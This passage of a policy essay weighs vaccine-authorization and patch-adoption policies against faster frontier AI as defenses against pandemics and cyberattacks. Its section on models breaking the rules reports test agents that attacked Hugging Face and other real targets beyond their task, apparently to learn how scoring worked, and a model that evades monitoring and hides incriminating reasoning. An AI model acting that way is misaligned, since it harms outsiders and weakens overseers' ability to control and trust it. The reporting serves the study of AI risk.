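Covid-19 vaccine trials could not measure efficacy until enough volunteers had caught the virus. Moderna planned its first analysis for when 53 had fallen ill. If one in 1,000 of the 15,000 people on placebo falls ill each week, that is 15 cases a week, and 50 cases take a little over three weeks. At a tenth of that infection rate, 50 cases take 33 weeks, however well designed the vaccine is.

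Pfizer used AI to clean its trial data and finalized its database 22 hours after the last entries, according to CEPI, instead of the usual three to six weeks. That saved far more time than Moderna could have saved by designing its vaccine instantly.

Moderna told Congress that it began preparing for large-scale manufacturing, with help from the US government, before it knew whether its vaccine worked (*Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*, 2021). Manufacturing therefore added little to the 342 days. Even so, Moderna had delivered only 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, enough to give two doses to less than 3 percent of Americans.

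Other makers lost much more time at this stage. King (2024) judges in *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* that 27 of the 32 vaccines authorized by the end of 2021 had little effect on the course of the pandemic. The other five averted an estimated 17 million deaths in the first year of vaccination, and their makers were all able to expand production quickly. Novavax, by contrast, had sold its only factory in 2019. It announced 90 percent efficacy in June 2021, but the vaccine's purity varied between contract plants, and the US did not authorize it until July 2022.

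### What governments can settle in advance

Each of the following policies moves some work to before an emergency, or allows a product to be used on less evidence during one.

| Instrument | What it does | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorization (EUA) | Allows use in the US before full approval | The health secretary declares that an emergency, or a significant potential for one, justifies it |
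| Animal Rule | Lets the FDA approve a product on animal evidence of effectiveness | Human trials of effectiveness would be unethical or impractical |
| Platform technology designation | Lets a developer reuse data from an approved product for a new one built the same way | The developer applies, and the FDA agrees that the method carries over |
| EU mock-up dossier | Approves a flu vaccine made with a stand-in strain | Authorities declare a pandemic, and the maker swaps in the real strain |
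| Pre-agreed trial protocol | Settles how to test a product | An outbreak begins |
| Stockpile | Holds finished products | Officials release them |
| PREP Act declaration | Protects US makers and health workers from most lawsuits | The health secretary finds an emergency or a credible risk of one |

An EUA requires less evidence than full approval. The FDA must conclude that the threat can cause serious or life-threatening disease, that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The agency can also require more, as it did when it told makers of Covid vaccines to show at least 50 percent efficacy and to follow volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose.

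Developers can submit manufacturing, animal and early human data before any emergency, in what the FDA calls a pre-EUA file, so that FDA reviewers have less to read when an emergency comes. Filing and review took under a month for the first Covid vaccines, compared with about 12 months for earlier vaccines, according to CEPI. A file submitted years ahead could shorten the review further, but it could have cut at most 18 days from Moderna's timeline. It would save more time if it also let an agency authorize a product without a new Phase 3 trial.

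The Animal Rule, which dates from 2002, removes the need for an efficacy trial in people. It covers threats such as smallpox and nerve agents, to which no one may deliberately expose volunteers. Researchers must understand how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it. They must usually show the effect in more than one animal species, measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival, and have enough data to choose an effective human dose. They must still test safety in people.

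Congress created the platform designation in December 2022. A company with one approved mRNA vaccine could use it to avoid repeating some safety and manufacturing studies for the next one, but would still have to show that the new vaccine works.

Agreeing on a trial beforehand can save weeks. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan ebolavirus on 30 January 2025, and researchers began vaccinating contacts of patients four days later because they already had a candidate vaccine and a protocol. The outbreak ended with too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked. Trials in several countries also need several approvals. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, regulators reviewed trial plans faster, but *Developing Vaccines for SARS-CoV-2 and Future Epidemics and Pandemics* notes that local regulators still had no explicit way to rely on the recommendations of agencies such as the FDA.

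Hardly anyone buys a vaccine before an outbreak. Stockpiling solves this problem by making the government the customer, but stockpiled products expire. When mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread to the United States in May 2022, the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses of the approved vaccine, after more than 20 million had expired. Nearly 800,000 finished doses were in Denmark, where they had to wait until July because the FDA had not yet cleared the plant that bottled them. An earlier inspection would have prevented that delay at little cost.

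### Why vaccine makers get less liability

Governments reduce emergency vaccine makers' liability for harm, whereas lawmakers who want safer software propose increasing its producers' liability. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, and the US vaccination program could not start until Congress made the government the defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine.

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 turned that improvised solution into a standing power. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, people injured by a covered product cannot sue its maker, its distributor or the nurse who gave it, except for willful misconduct. The secretary can issue the declaration before an emergency, so companies can know their legal risk when they decide whether to build a factory.

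It makes sense to hold software makers liable but shield vaccine makers in an emergency, because the two markets fail in different ways. A software maker that skips a security review saves money and leaves customers with the losses, so liability pushes it to take more care. A vaccine maker in an emergency captures only part of the benefit it gives millions of people, since each dose also protects those around the person who takes it. If the maker had to pay for every rare injury, it might reasonably decide not to sell the vaccine. With the maker shielded from lawsuits, FDA review has to keep the product safe.

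Under the PREP Act, a federal program pays the medical bills and lost income of people injured by countermeasures, but nothing for pain, and they generally have one year to apply. By June 2024 it had received more than 13,000 Covid claims and decided about a quarter of them. Slow compensation may undermine the purpose of the liability protection, because people who doubt they would get help after an injury have one more reason to refuse the vaccine.

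### Can a vaccine be ready in 100 days?

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments endorsed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Meeting that target for Covid would have meant having them by April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, instead of December, when it had recorded almost 70 million, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*.

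CEPI estimated that the best existing methods could produce a vaccine in 250 to 300 days if developers still had to complete a Phase 3 trial. Its 100-day plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine for a related virus, eight weeks to test it in people and one week for approval. Most of the time saved comes from accepting less evidence. Regulators would allow the vaccine for people at highest risk once it produced a good immune response, and data on whether it prevented disease would come later. CEPI says governments should do this only with safeguards worked out beforehand. AI could help by finding early signs in the blood that predict protection, but regulators would have to agree in advance to accept them as evidence.

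CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days. Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious disease institute during the pandemic, called this target wishful thinking in some respects. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he thought that 100 days might be enough to show in a smaller trial that a vaccine worked, but he doubted that a 30,000-person trial would fit, and he expected production for everyone to take longer. In one model, cited in *Pandemic preparedness and response*, the chance of another pandemic as devastating as Covid within ten years is 27.5 percent, falling to 8.1 percent if countries roll out effective vaccines within 100 days. That lower figure assumes faster delivery than CEPI's target requires.

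An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, declared on 15 May 2026, is now testing the preparations. The Bundibugyo virus causes it, and no approved vaccine exists for that virus. Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026) reported that the University of Oxford adapted the technology behind its Covid vaccine and took a candidate from concept to clinical trial in eight weeks, with the first injection announced on 24 July. Efficacy testing began on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), 129 days after that announcement and 199 days after the outbreak was declared.

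Confirmed cases had passed 7,200 by 13 September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and 12,100 by the end of November. The manufacturer has produced about 620,000 doses, so the wait is now mainly for evidence. The Tumaini trial should speed up later steps because it can add new candidates without starting over. It began in October with a vaccine for a different Ebola virus, and a Moderna candidate should join soon.

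Tumaini vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients, which works only if health workers can find those contacts. More than six months into the outbreak, new cases were still appearing among people nobody was monitoring, and most deaths were occurring outside treatment centers, according to Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026). Even an effective vaccine would not reach many people at risk until tracing improved.

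### Preparedness after the 2025 cuts

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the 100 Days Mission, concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes falling research budgets, few drugs in mid-stage trials and dependence on a handful of funders. The report also lists gains, such as nine African regulators that now meet a World Health Organization (WHO) standard for well-functioning agencies. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

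The United States, long the largest of those funders, made some of the deepest cuts. In 2025 it cancelled more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu in people, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). That August, the health department also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other technologies. The government also closed Project NextGen, which was developing improved Covid vaccines, and a network of university centers searching for antiviral drugs.

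In December 2025, CEPI gave Moderna $54.3 million to continue late-stage work on its bird flu vaccine, less than a tenth of what the United States withdrew. This work would provide human data before a pandemic, when waiting until afterwards would make it the slowest evidence to gather. The United States still supports the field, as the State Department helps fund CEPI's Bundibugyo program, which includes Moderna's mRNA candidate.

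### The flu vaccines Europe approved in advance

The EU's mock-up dossiers had their main test in 2009. Because flu changes constantly, nobody could make the right pandemic vaccine beforehand. Manufacturers instead made a vaccine with H5N1 bird flu, tested it in people and received approval for the method. If a pandemic came, they could switch to the new strain and submit mainly the data on it. By March 2009 the EU had approved four of these vaccines, including GlaxoSmithKline's Pandemrix.

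Scientists identified the new H1N1 swine flu in April 2009, and the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Manufacturers adapted three of the four approved vaccines to the new virus. The European Commission authorized two of them on 29 September, 110 days after the WHO's declaration, and the third the following week. The mock-up files may not have been necessary to achieve this speed. The FDA approved four H1N1 vaccines on 15 September, two weeks before the first European authorizations, by treating them as routine strain changes to seasonal flu vaccines it had already licensed. Both routes reused existing approvals, but the European one also covered new adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response and let a factory get more doses from the same amount of virus material.

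The vaccines still arrived late. Most campaigns started between mid-October and early November, and protection takes two to three weeks to develop. Infections peaked in late October in Britain and between mid-November and early December in much of continental Europe. Someone vaccinated on 26 October, the first day of Germany's campaign, gained protection around the peak of the wave.

Uptake varied even more than timing. VENICE, a network of European vaccination experts, surveyed 22 countries and found that coverage ranged from 0.4 to 59 percent of the population. Sweden vaccinated about 60 percent of its people, while France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 8 percent. Both countries had the same legal approval available, so the difference came from how they ran their campaigns and how much people trusted them. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, a paper on the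 lessons of Covid for the US biomedical agency BARDA, treats full FDA approval as a way to increase confidence and uptake, but the French figures show that approval alone may achieve little.

In August 2010, Swedish and Finnish doctors reported that unusual numbers of children had developed narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden sleep, after receiving the Pandemrix vaccine. Finnish researchers estimated one additional case for every 16,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19. More than 30 million Europeans received the vaccine, and by 2015 authorities had received over 1,300 reports of narcolepsy. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency restricted its use in people under 20. Scientists still disagree about the mechanism.

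A longer approval process would probably not have found the problem. Moderna's Phase 3 trial gave its vaccine to 15,000 people. If a trial had given this vaccine to as many children, the Finnish rate would have produced about one additional case, too few to distinguish from chance. Authorities can detect such a rare injury only by monitoring large numbers of people after the campaign begins, and they can limit the damage by vaccinating the groups at highest risk first. Officials also had to weigh the injuries against a pandemic that turned out milder than they had feared. Several governments had agreed to cover the maker's liability, and they later compensated patients.

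### A smallpox drug that failed against mpox

The FDA approved tecovirimat, an antiviral drug, for smallpox in July 2018 under the Animal Rule. No one had caught smallpox since 1978, so a human trial was impossible. Researchers infected monkeys with the mpox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox, both relatives of smallpox, at doses that killed nearly all the untreated animals. In the main studies, about nine in ten treated animals survived. Safety tests in 359 healthy volunteers found mostly mild side effects. The US stockpile already held about two million courses.

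The 2022 mpox outbreak let doctors test the smallpox drug tecovirimat in people with a closely related disease. Because it was approved only for smallpox, American doctors at first had to complete extensive paperwork for each mpox patient, even though the government had plenty of the drug.

Two randomized trials then found no benefit on their main measure. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 597 patients received tecovirimat or a placebo, and skin lesions healed at about the same speed in both groups. An international trial called STOMP stopped enrolling in December 2024 after an interim analysis found that the drug neither healed lesions faster nor reduced pain. In the Congolese trial, the death rate did not differ between the groups. It was 1.7 percent overall, compared with 3.6 percent or more in the country's outbreaks generally. All the patients in that trial received good hospital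 care, which may have helped them more than the stockpiled drug could have.

Tecovirimat could still work against smallpox despite these results. The monkeys received a lethal dose of virus and usually began treatment four days later. In one small study, five of six survived when treatment began on the fourth or fifth day, but only three of six when it began on the sixth. The human patients usually sought care after their rash had appeared, and most would have recovered without any drug. A drug that prevents death when given early may do little to heal a milder illness. But the human trials weaken the case for relying on the stockpile, because they provide good evidence that the drug had disappointing results in people infected with a relative of smallpox. They also show why a drug approved on animal data needs a human trial protocol ready for the first outbreak in which a trial is possible.

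### If nobody foresaw the pathogen

A stockpile helps only against threats similar to those it was bought for, and even a related virus can be too different. When the Bundibugyo outbreak began, the Congo already had access to a licensed vaccine against the most common Ebola virus, but researchers had to start a trial to learn whether it would work against Bundibugyo, a related virus. An engineered pathogen, which AI may make easier to create, could be designed to differ from natural viruses, perhaps by changing the protein that existing vaccines target.

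Vaccine platforms would still be useful because a developer can insert a new genetic sequence into a method that regulators already know. The eight weeks the Oxford team took is a reasonable benchmark for reaching a first trial when the virus belongs to a known family. Doses for the general public would take many more months, even if the first design succeeded.

Antivirals that work against a whole family of viruses could fill part of that gap, but few are close to ready. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that developers had dropped several candidates as outbreaks faded or company strategies changed. The closed American research centers had been looking for such drugs.

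Masks and cleaner air can protect people from an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. A US N95 respirator must filter out at least 95 percent of test particles, whatever they carry, although more get through if it fits poorly. Governments can stock reusable respirators for hospital, power and water workers years in advance. The difficulty, again, is getting people to use them. In a trial across about 600 villages in Bangladesh during the Covid pandemic, free masks and active promotion raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. Most of those masks were of lower quality than respirators.

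Air cleaning needs no decision from the people it protects, much like an automatic software update. If an infected person releases virus into a well-mixed room at a steady rate, its concentration eventually settles at

*C* = *E* / (*V* × *k*)

*E* is the amount of virus released per hour, *V* is the volume of the room, and *k* is how many times per hour ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light clear the equivalent of all the room's air. Raising *k* from 2 to 6 cuts the virus concentration by two-thirds. In one room-sized test chamber, lamps emitting far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, reduced live airborne bacteria by 98 percent.

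The formula does not cover two people talking face to face, who share air before it mixes with the rest of the room. No large trials have measured how much far-UVC reduces infection in ordinary buildings. Owners would have to install the equipment before an outbreak, but most of the benefit would go to visitors and the people they would otherwise infect. A company deciding whether to patch its software faces the same externality. Far-UVC would do little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids.

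## What risks does each route add?

Adoption policies make people rely more on updates, so the main risk they add is that a faulty or hijacked update reaches many machines before anyone notices. Such updates have cost billions of dollars, but the affected organizations have so far been able to rebuild their systems. Faster progress in frontier AI gives attackers better tools, makes models harder to control and leaves defenders less time to prepare. Tests and incidents in 2026 provided evidence about parts of these dangers, but the worst outcomes are still forecasts.

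### When the update does the damage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches for intruders and runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to large organizations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and banks, broadcasters and some emergency call centers lost service. Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies lost a total of $5.4 billion.

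The update contained new detection rules, one of which made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list that held only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mistake, and the company sent such rules to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not start properly to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its customers' Windows machines were back online.

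A hijacked update can do harm without any visible failure. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, sent customers updates in which Russian spies had hidden a backdoor. The updates carried the company's valid digital signature, so customers had little reason to distrust them. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the tampered software, but in February 2021 the White House counted only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the spies had gone on to break into, roughly 0.6 percent of the 18,000.

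The costliest case came in 2017, when Russian military hackers used an update to a Ukrainian tax program to spread NotPetya, code that made computers unusable. It reached companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

The victims of NotPetya rebuilt their networks and CrowdStrike's customers restored their machines, but nobody can take back the secrets stolen through SolarWinds. A destructive update to an operating system that runs on a billion machines would be far worse than any of these cases. But adoption policies are responsible for only part of this risk, since customers in all three cases were installing updates without a government deadline.

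### Install now or test first?

A short deadline for installing updates leaves less time to test them. Whether the speed is worth the added risk depends on the machine. Suppose, in an invented example, that attackers have a 0.05 percent chance each day of using an unpatched flaw to cause a $1 million loss. Each day of delay then costs $500 on average. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 fails badly enough to cost $200,000, and that a day of testing would catch four in five of those failures. That day of testing would save $160 on average, less than the $500 cost of the delay, so the owner should install the update at once.

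If the machine is not on the public internet and the chance of a break-in is a tenth as high, a day's delay costs only $50 and the test is worthwhile. CISA's table reflects similar reasoning, with shorter time limits for exposed machines.

Makers can reduce the conflict by sending an update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The others would have received the new rules an hour later, which matters little under a three-day deadline. CrowdStrike now releases these rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. Makers can also build in rollback, an automatic return to the last working version, but it has to work on a machine that cannot start normally.

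A short staged release would not have exposed the SolarWinds operation, because the hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks. Vendors have to protect the systems that build and sign their software, and customers can limit which machines a program may contact.

Using security software from more than one supplier limits the damage from both faulty and hijacked updates. A hospital that runs one supplier's software on half of its machines and another's on the rest would lose at most half of them to a single bad update. However, its staff would have to learn and patch two products, and spies could attack it through either supplier.

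Other adoption policies also carry risks. A vaccine can cause an injury too rare for trials to detect, as Pandemrix did, and a central store of flaw reports attracts spies.

### What stronger models give attackers

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and on expert tests in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system.

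Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published supporting evidence on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed against a small, weakly defended network.

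AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the new test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

The test conditions favored the models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to intrusions, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that many real networks may be less secure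 than the simulated one.

Criminals who use the public version of Astra must also get past its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 36 percent chance of getting at least one through. Separate filters and account monitoring might stop the attacker, so misuse should succeed less often than this calculation suggests.

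AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These attacks show that AI is already being misused, but not how much the newest models contributed.

It is still uncertain whether further AI progress will help attackers more than defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the US security think tank CNAS, argues that attackers may gain more if the best models are expensive to run. At $168 a run, testing 1,000 networks once each would cost $168,000, while an attacker could choose just one network. The report adds that the outcome is not fixed, and recommends stronger cybersecurity policies and research on AI that favors defense.

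### How much does AI help with biological weapons?

The evidence on biological misuse is thinner. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning make them considerably more capable. But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had a commercial interest in reporting less danger.

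*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial, found that AI models gave beginners little benefit in laboratory work. The 153 novices worked with AI models or with only ordinary internet resources, on tasks that used skills also needed to produce viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

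The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In a combined analysis, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial was therefore too small to rule out a substantial effect.

The trial and Anthropic's assessment are compatible because they concern different users and models. A beginner who cannot keep cells alive may gain little from expert advice that a well-equipped laboratory could use. The trial was also run in the summer of 2025, so it cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Nobody has measured whether AI makes a successful biological attack more likely, so any estimate of the effect is a forecast.

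### When models break the rules themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that can act through software tools, attacked another company without being told to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards and had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Those 700 seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to read the records with AI tools that were often unreliable,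 so the details are less certain than the overall course of events.

The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had broken into Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

Badly chosen tasks contributed to the problem. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it.

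In a similar incident, AISI noticed on 28 July that unusual data was leaving its research systems, and discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organizations, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents took 19 actions outside their task in 10 of 122 runs (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI had given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there, and it was not aware of any real-world harm.

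The evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. OpenAI built a test that imitated the July conditions and gave agents a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But AISI found that, in simulations, Astra made unrequested attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported these attacks in 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

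Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell it to.

These incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions and harm outsiders, at least when safeguards are reduced. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the July attack. In each case, people regained control once they noticed, so a lasting loss of control is still a forecast. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic say that some unreleased models are harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but outsiders cannot yet check this.

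### Less time to prepare

When a developer restricts a dangerous model, defenders can prepare until someone releases a comparable one without restrictions. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone could download and run without the developer's controls, trailed the leading closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

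Several months are enough to install most patches, but a town that sets its budget once a year can't replace its old pump controllers in that time. Haigh now advises organizations to find and address flaws within hours, and says the tools to protect them already exist.

Biological defenses take much longer to prepare than software defenses. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that a few weeks with Mythos may have been all that the owners of important software needed, whereas vaccines and stockpiles have long lead times. Suppose a country needs three years to stock respirators and set up disease surveillance, and a model that can help design dangerous pathogens would arrive in four. The country would be ready a year early. If AI progress were 50 percent faster, the model would arrive after two years and eight months, four months before the defenses were ready.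 These dates are invented, and real forecasts of when such a model will arrive are very uncertain.

### The risk of slowing down

Slower AI could also leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. In an opinion article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the consultant Brian Williamson argues that restrictions may mainly hold back defenders, because determined attackers will obtain capable models whatever the rules.

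The case is better evidence for giving defenders access to existing models than for speeding up AI. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had placed four to seven months behind the frontier, was good enough for the investigation. More capable models already existed but would not do the work. OpenAI plans to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue, which would address this problem without faster training.

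The shrinking gap between leading and open-weight models is a stronger argument against a long pause. If the leading developers stopped for six months while everyone else continued, open-weight models could catch up or nearly catch up, and defenders would lose most of their head start. The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers depend on the leaders' methods, because they would slow down too.

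OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter and have ended. After the July attack, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks, and it restarted the largest of the delayed runs on 28 August. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), less than a tenth of the shortest gap that AISI measured. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

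AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It has since resumed most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI used the September pause to have AI agents attack its own systems. The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in widely used web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security flaw, but did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw. In this case, AI improved software that many others use while the training of more capable models was on hold.

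OpenAI said the pause still put it at a competitive disadvantage, because it did not know whether other laboratories were taking similar precautions. A careful developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. OpenAI has therefore proposed common safety standards with limits on capability, InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), but has not said how anyone would enforce them.

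## Which route gives more defense for the risk it adds?

Adoption policies very probably give more defense per unit of added risk than faster AI progress does when a remedy already exists, such as a software patch or a vaccine. For undiscovered flaws and new pathogens, better AI could supply defenses that no law can bring into use today, so the better route depends on how much danger the same models create. Misaligned AI is the hardest case because there are few proven defenses to adopt. Nobody appears to have measured both sides of this comparison for real policies.

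### What should the measure be?

The obvious measure is a ratio:

Defense per unit of risk = expected harm averted ÷ expected harm added

Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. All the numbers in this part are invented. The losses could be in billions of dollars or thousands of lives.

| Option | Harm averted | Harm added | Ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
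| Adoption policy | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 9.9 |
| Faster frontier AI | 40 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

In this example, the adoption policy gives 50 times as much defense per unit of added risk, but faster AI has about twice the net benefit. A government that could choose only one and cared only about the expected result should choose faster AI.

The ratio is more useful when people will accept only a limited amount of added risk. If the limit is 2 units and the effects shrink in proportion, the government can pursue only a tenth of the speedup, which would avert 4 units. Five adoption policies like the one in the table would avert 50 units and add only 0.5, if they did not overlap. Such a limit makes most sense for irreversible harms, such as a lasting loss of control over AI.

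The ratio is also easy to distort. If the adoption policy adds 0.5 units of harm instead of 0.1, its ratio falls from 100 to 20, while its net benefit barely changes. The way an analyst counts harms can change the ratio too. Suppose 15 of the 20 units of harm that faster AI adds are extra cyberattacks. An analyst who subtracts them from the cyberattacks that AI prevents will report 25 units averted and 5 added, which raises the ratio from 2 to 5 but leaves the net benefit at 20.

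Governments can usually pursue both routes, so they need to know how much defense and risk each further step would add. Suppose the speedup comes in three steps.

| Step | Extra harm averted | Extra harm added | Extra net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The totals are still 40 and 20, but the last step does more harm than good, which the overall ratio of 2 doesn't show. A government that stops after the second step gets a net benefit of 22 instead of 20.

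Each route also changes the value of the other. If both prevent some of the same attacks, together they might avert 44 units instead of 50. The adoption policy would then avert only 4 units beyond what faster AI does, but it would still be worthwhile because it adds just 0.1. The routes can also strengthen each other. In the CSET model, writing patches faster helped more once owners installed them quickly.

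### Where a remedy already exists

When a known flaw has a patch, owners still have to install it. A policy can prevent much of the harm by getting them to install the few hundred patches a year that matter most, and the main risk it adds is a faulty update. More capable AI might make installation easier, but existing models may already be able to do much of that work, and each new model also helps attackers write exploits. For these flaws, adoption policies therefore give more defense for the risk they add. They probably have the larger net benefit too, unless the next models can get patches onto machines that their owners neglect.

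The same reasoning applies to many pathogens that already have a countermeasure. In 2022, mpox vaccine was held in Denmark awaiting a plant inspection. An earlier inspection would have released it sooner at almost no added risk, which a better AI model would not have done. However, a stockpiled product may not work, as the trials of tecovirimat for mpox showed.

### Where nobody has a remedy yet

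Better AI has a clear advantage over adoption policies against unknown flaws, because an owner cannot install a patch for a flaw that nobody has found. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities that OpenAI released to a small number of approved customers on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* (UA.News) reports that researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high in severity. OpenAI also produced exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. It sent the developers information on 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes.

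It is less clear how many of these discoveries now protect anyone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws. But ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* reported that Mozilla had fixed only some of them and that the Linux maintainers still had to review candidate patches.

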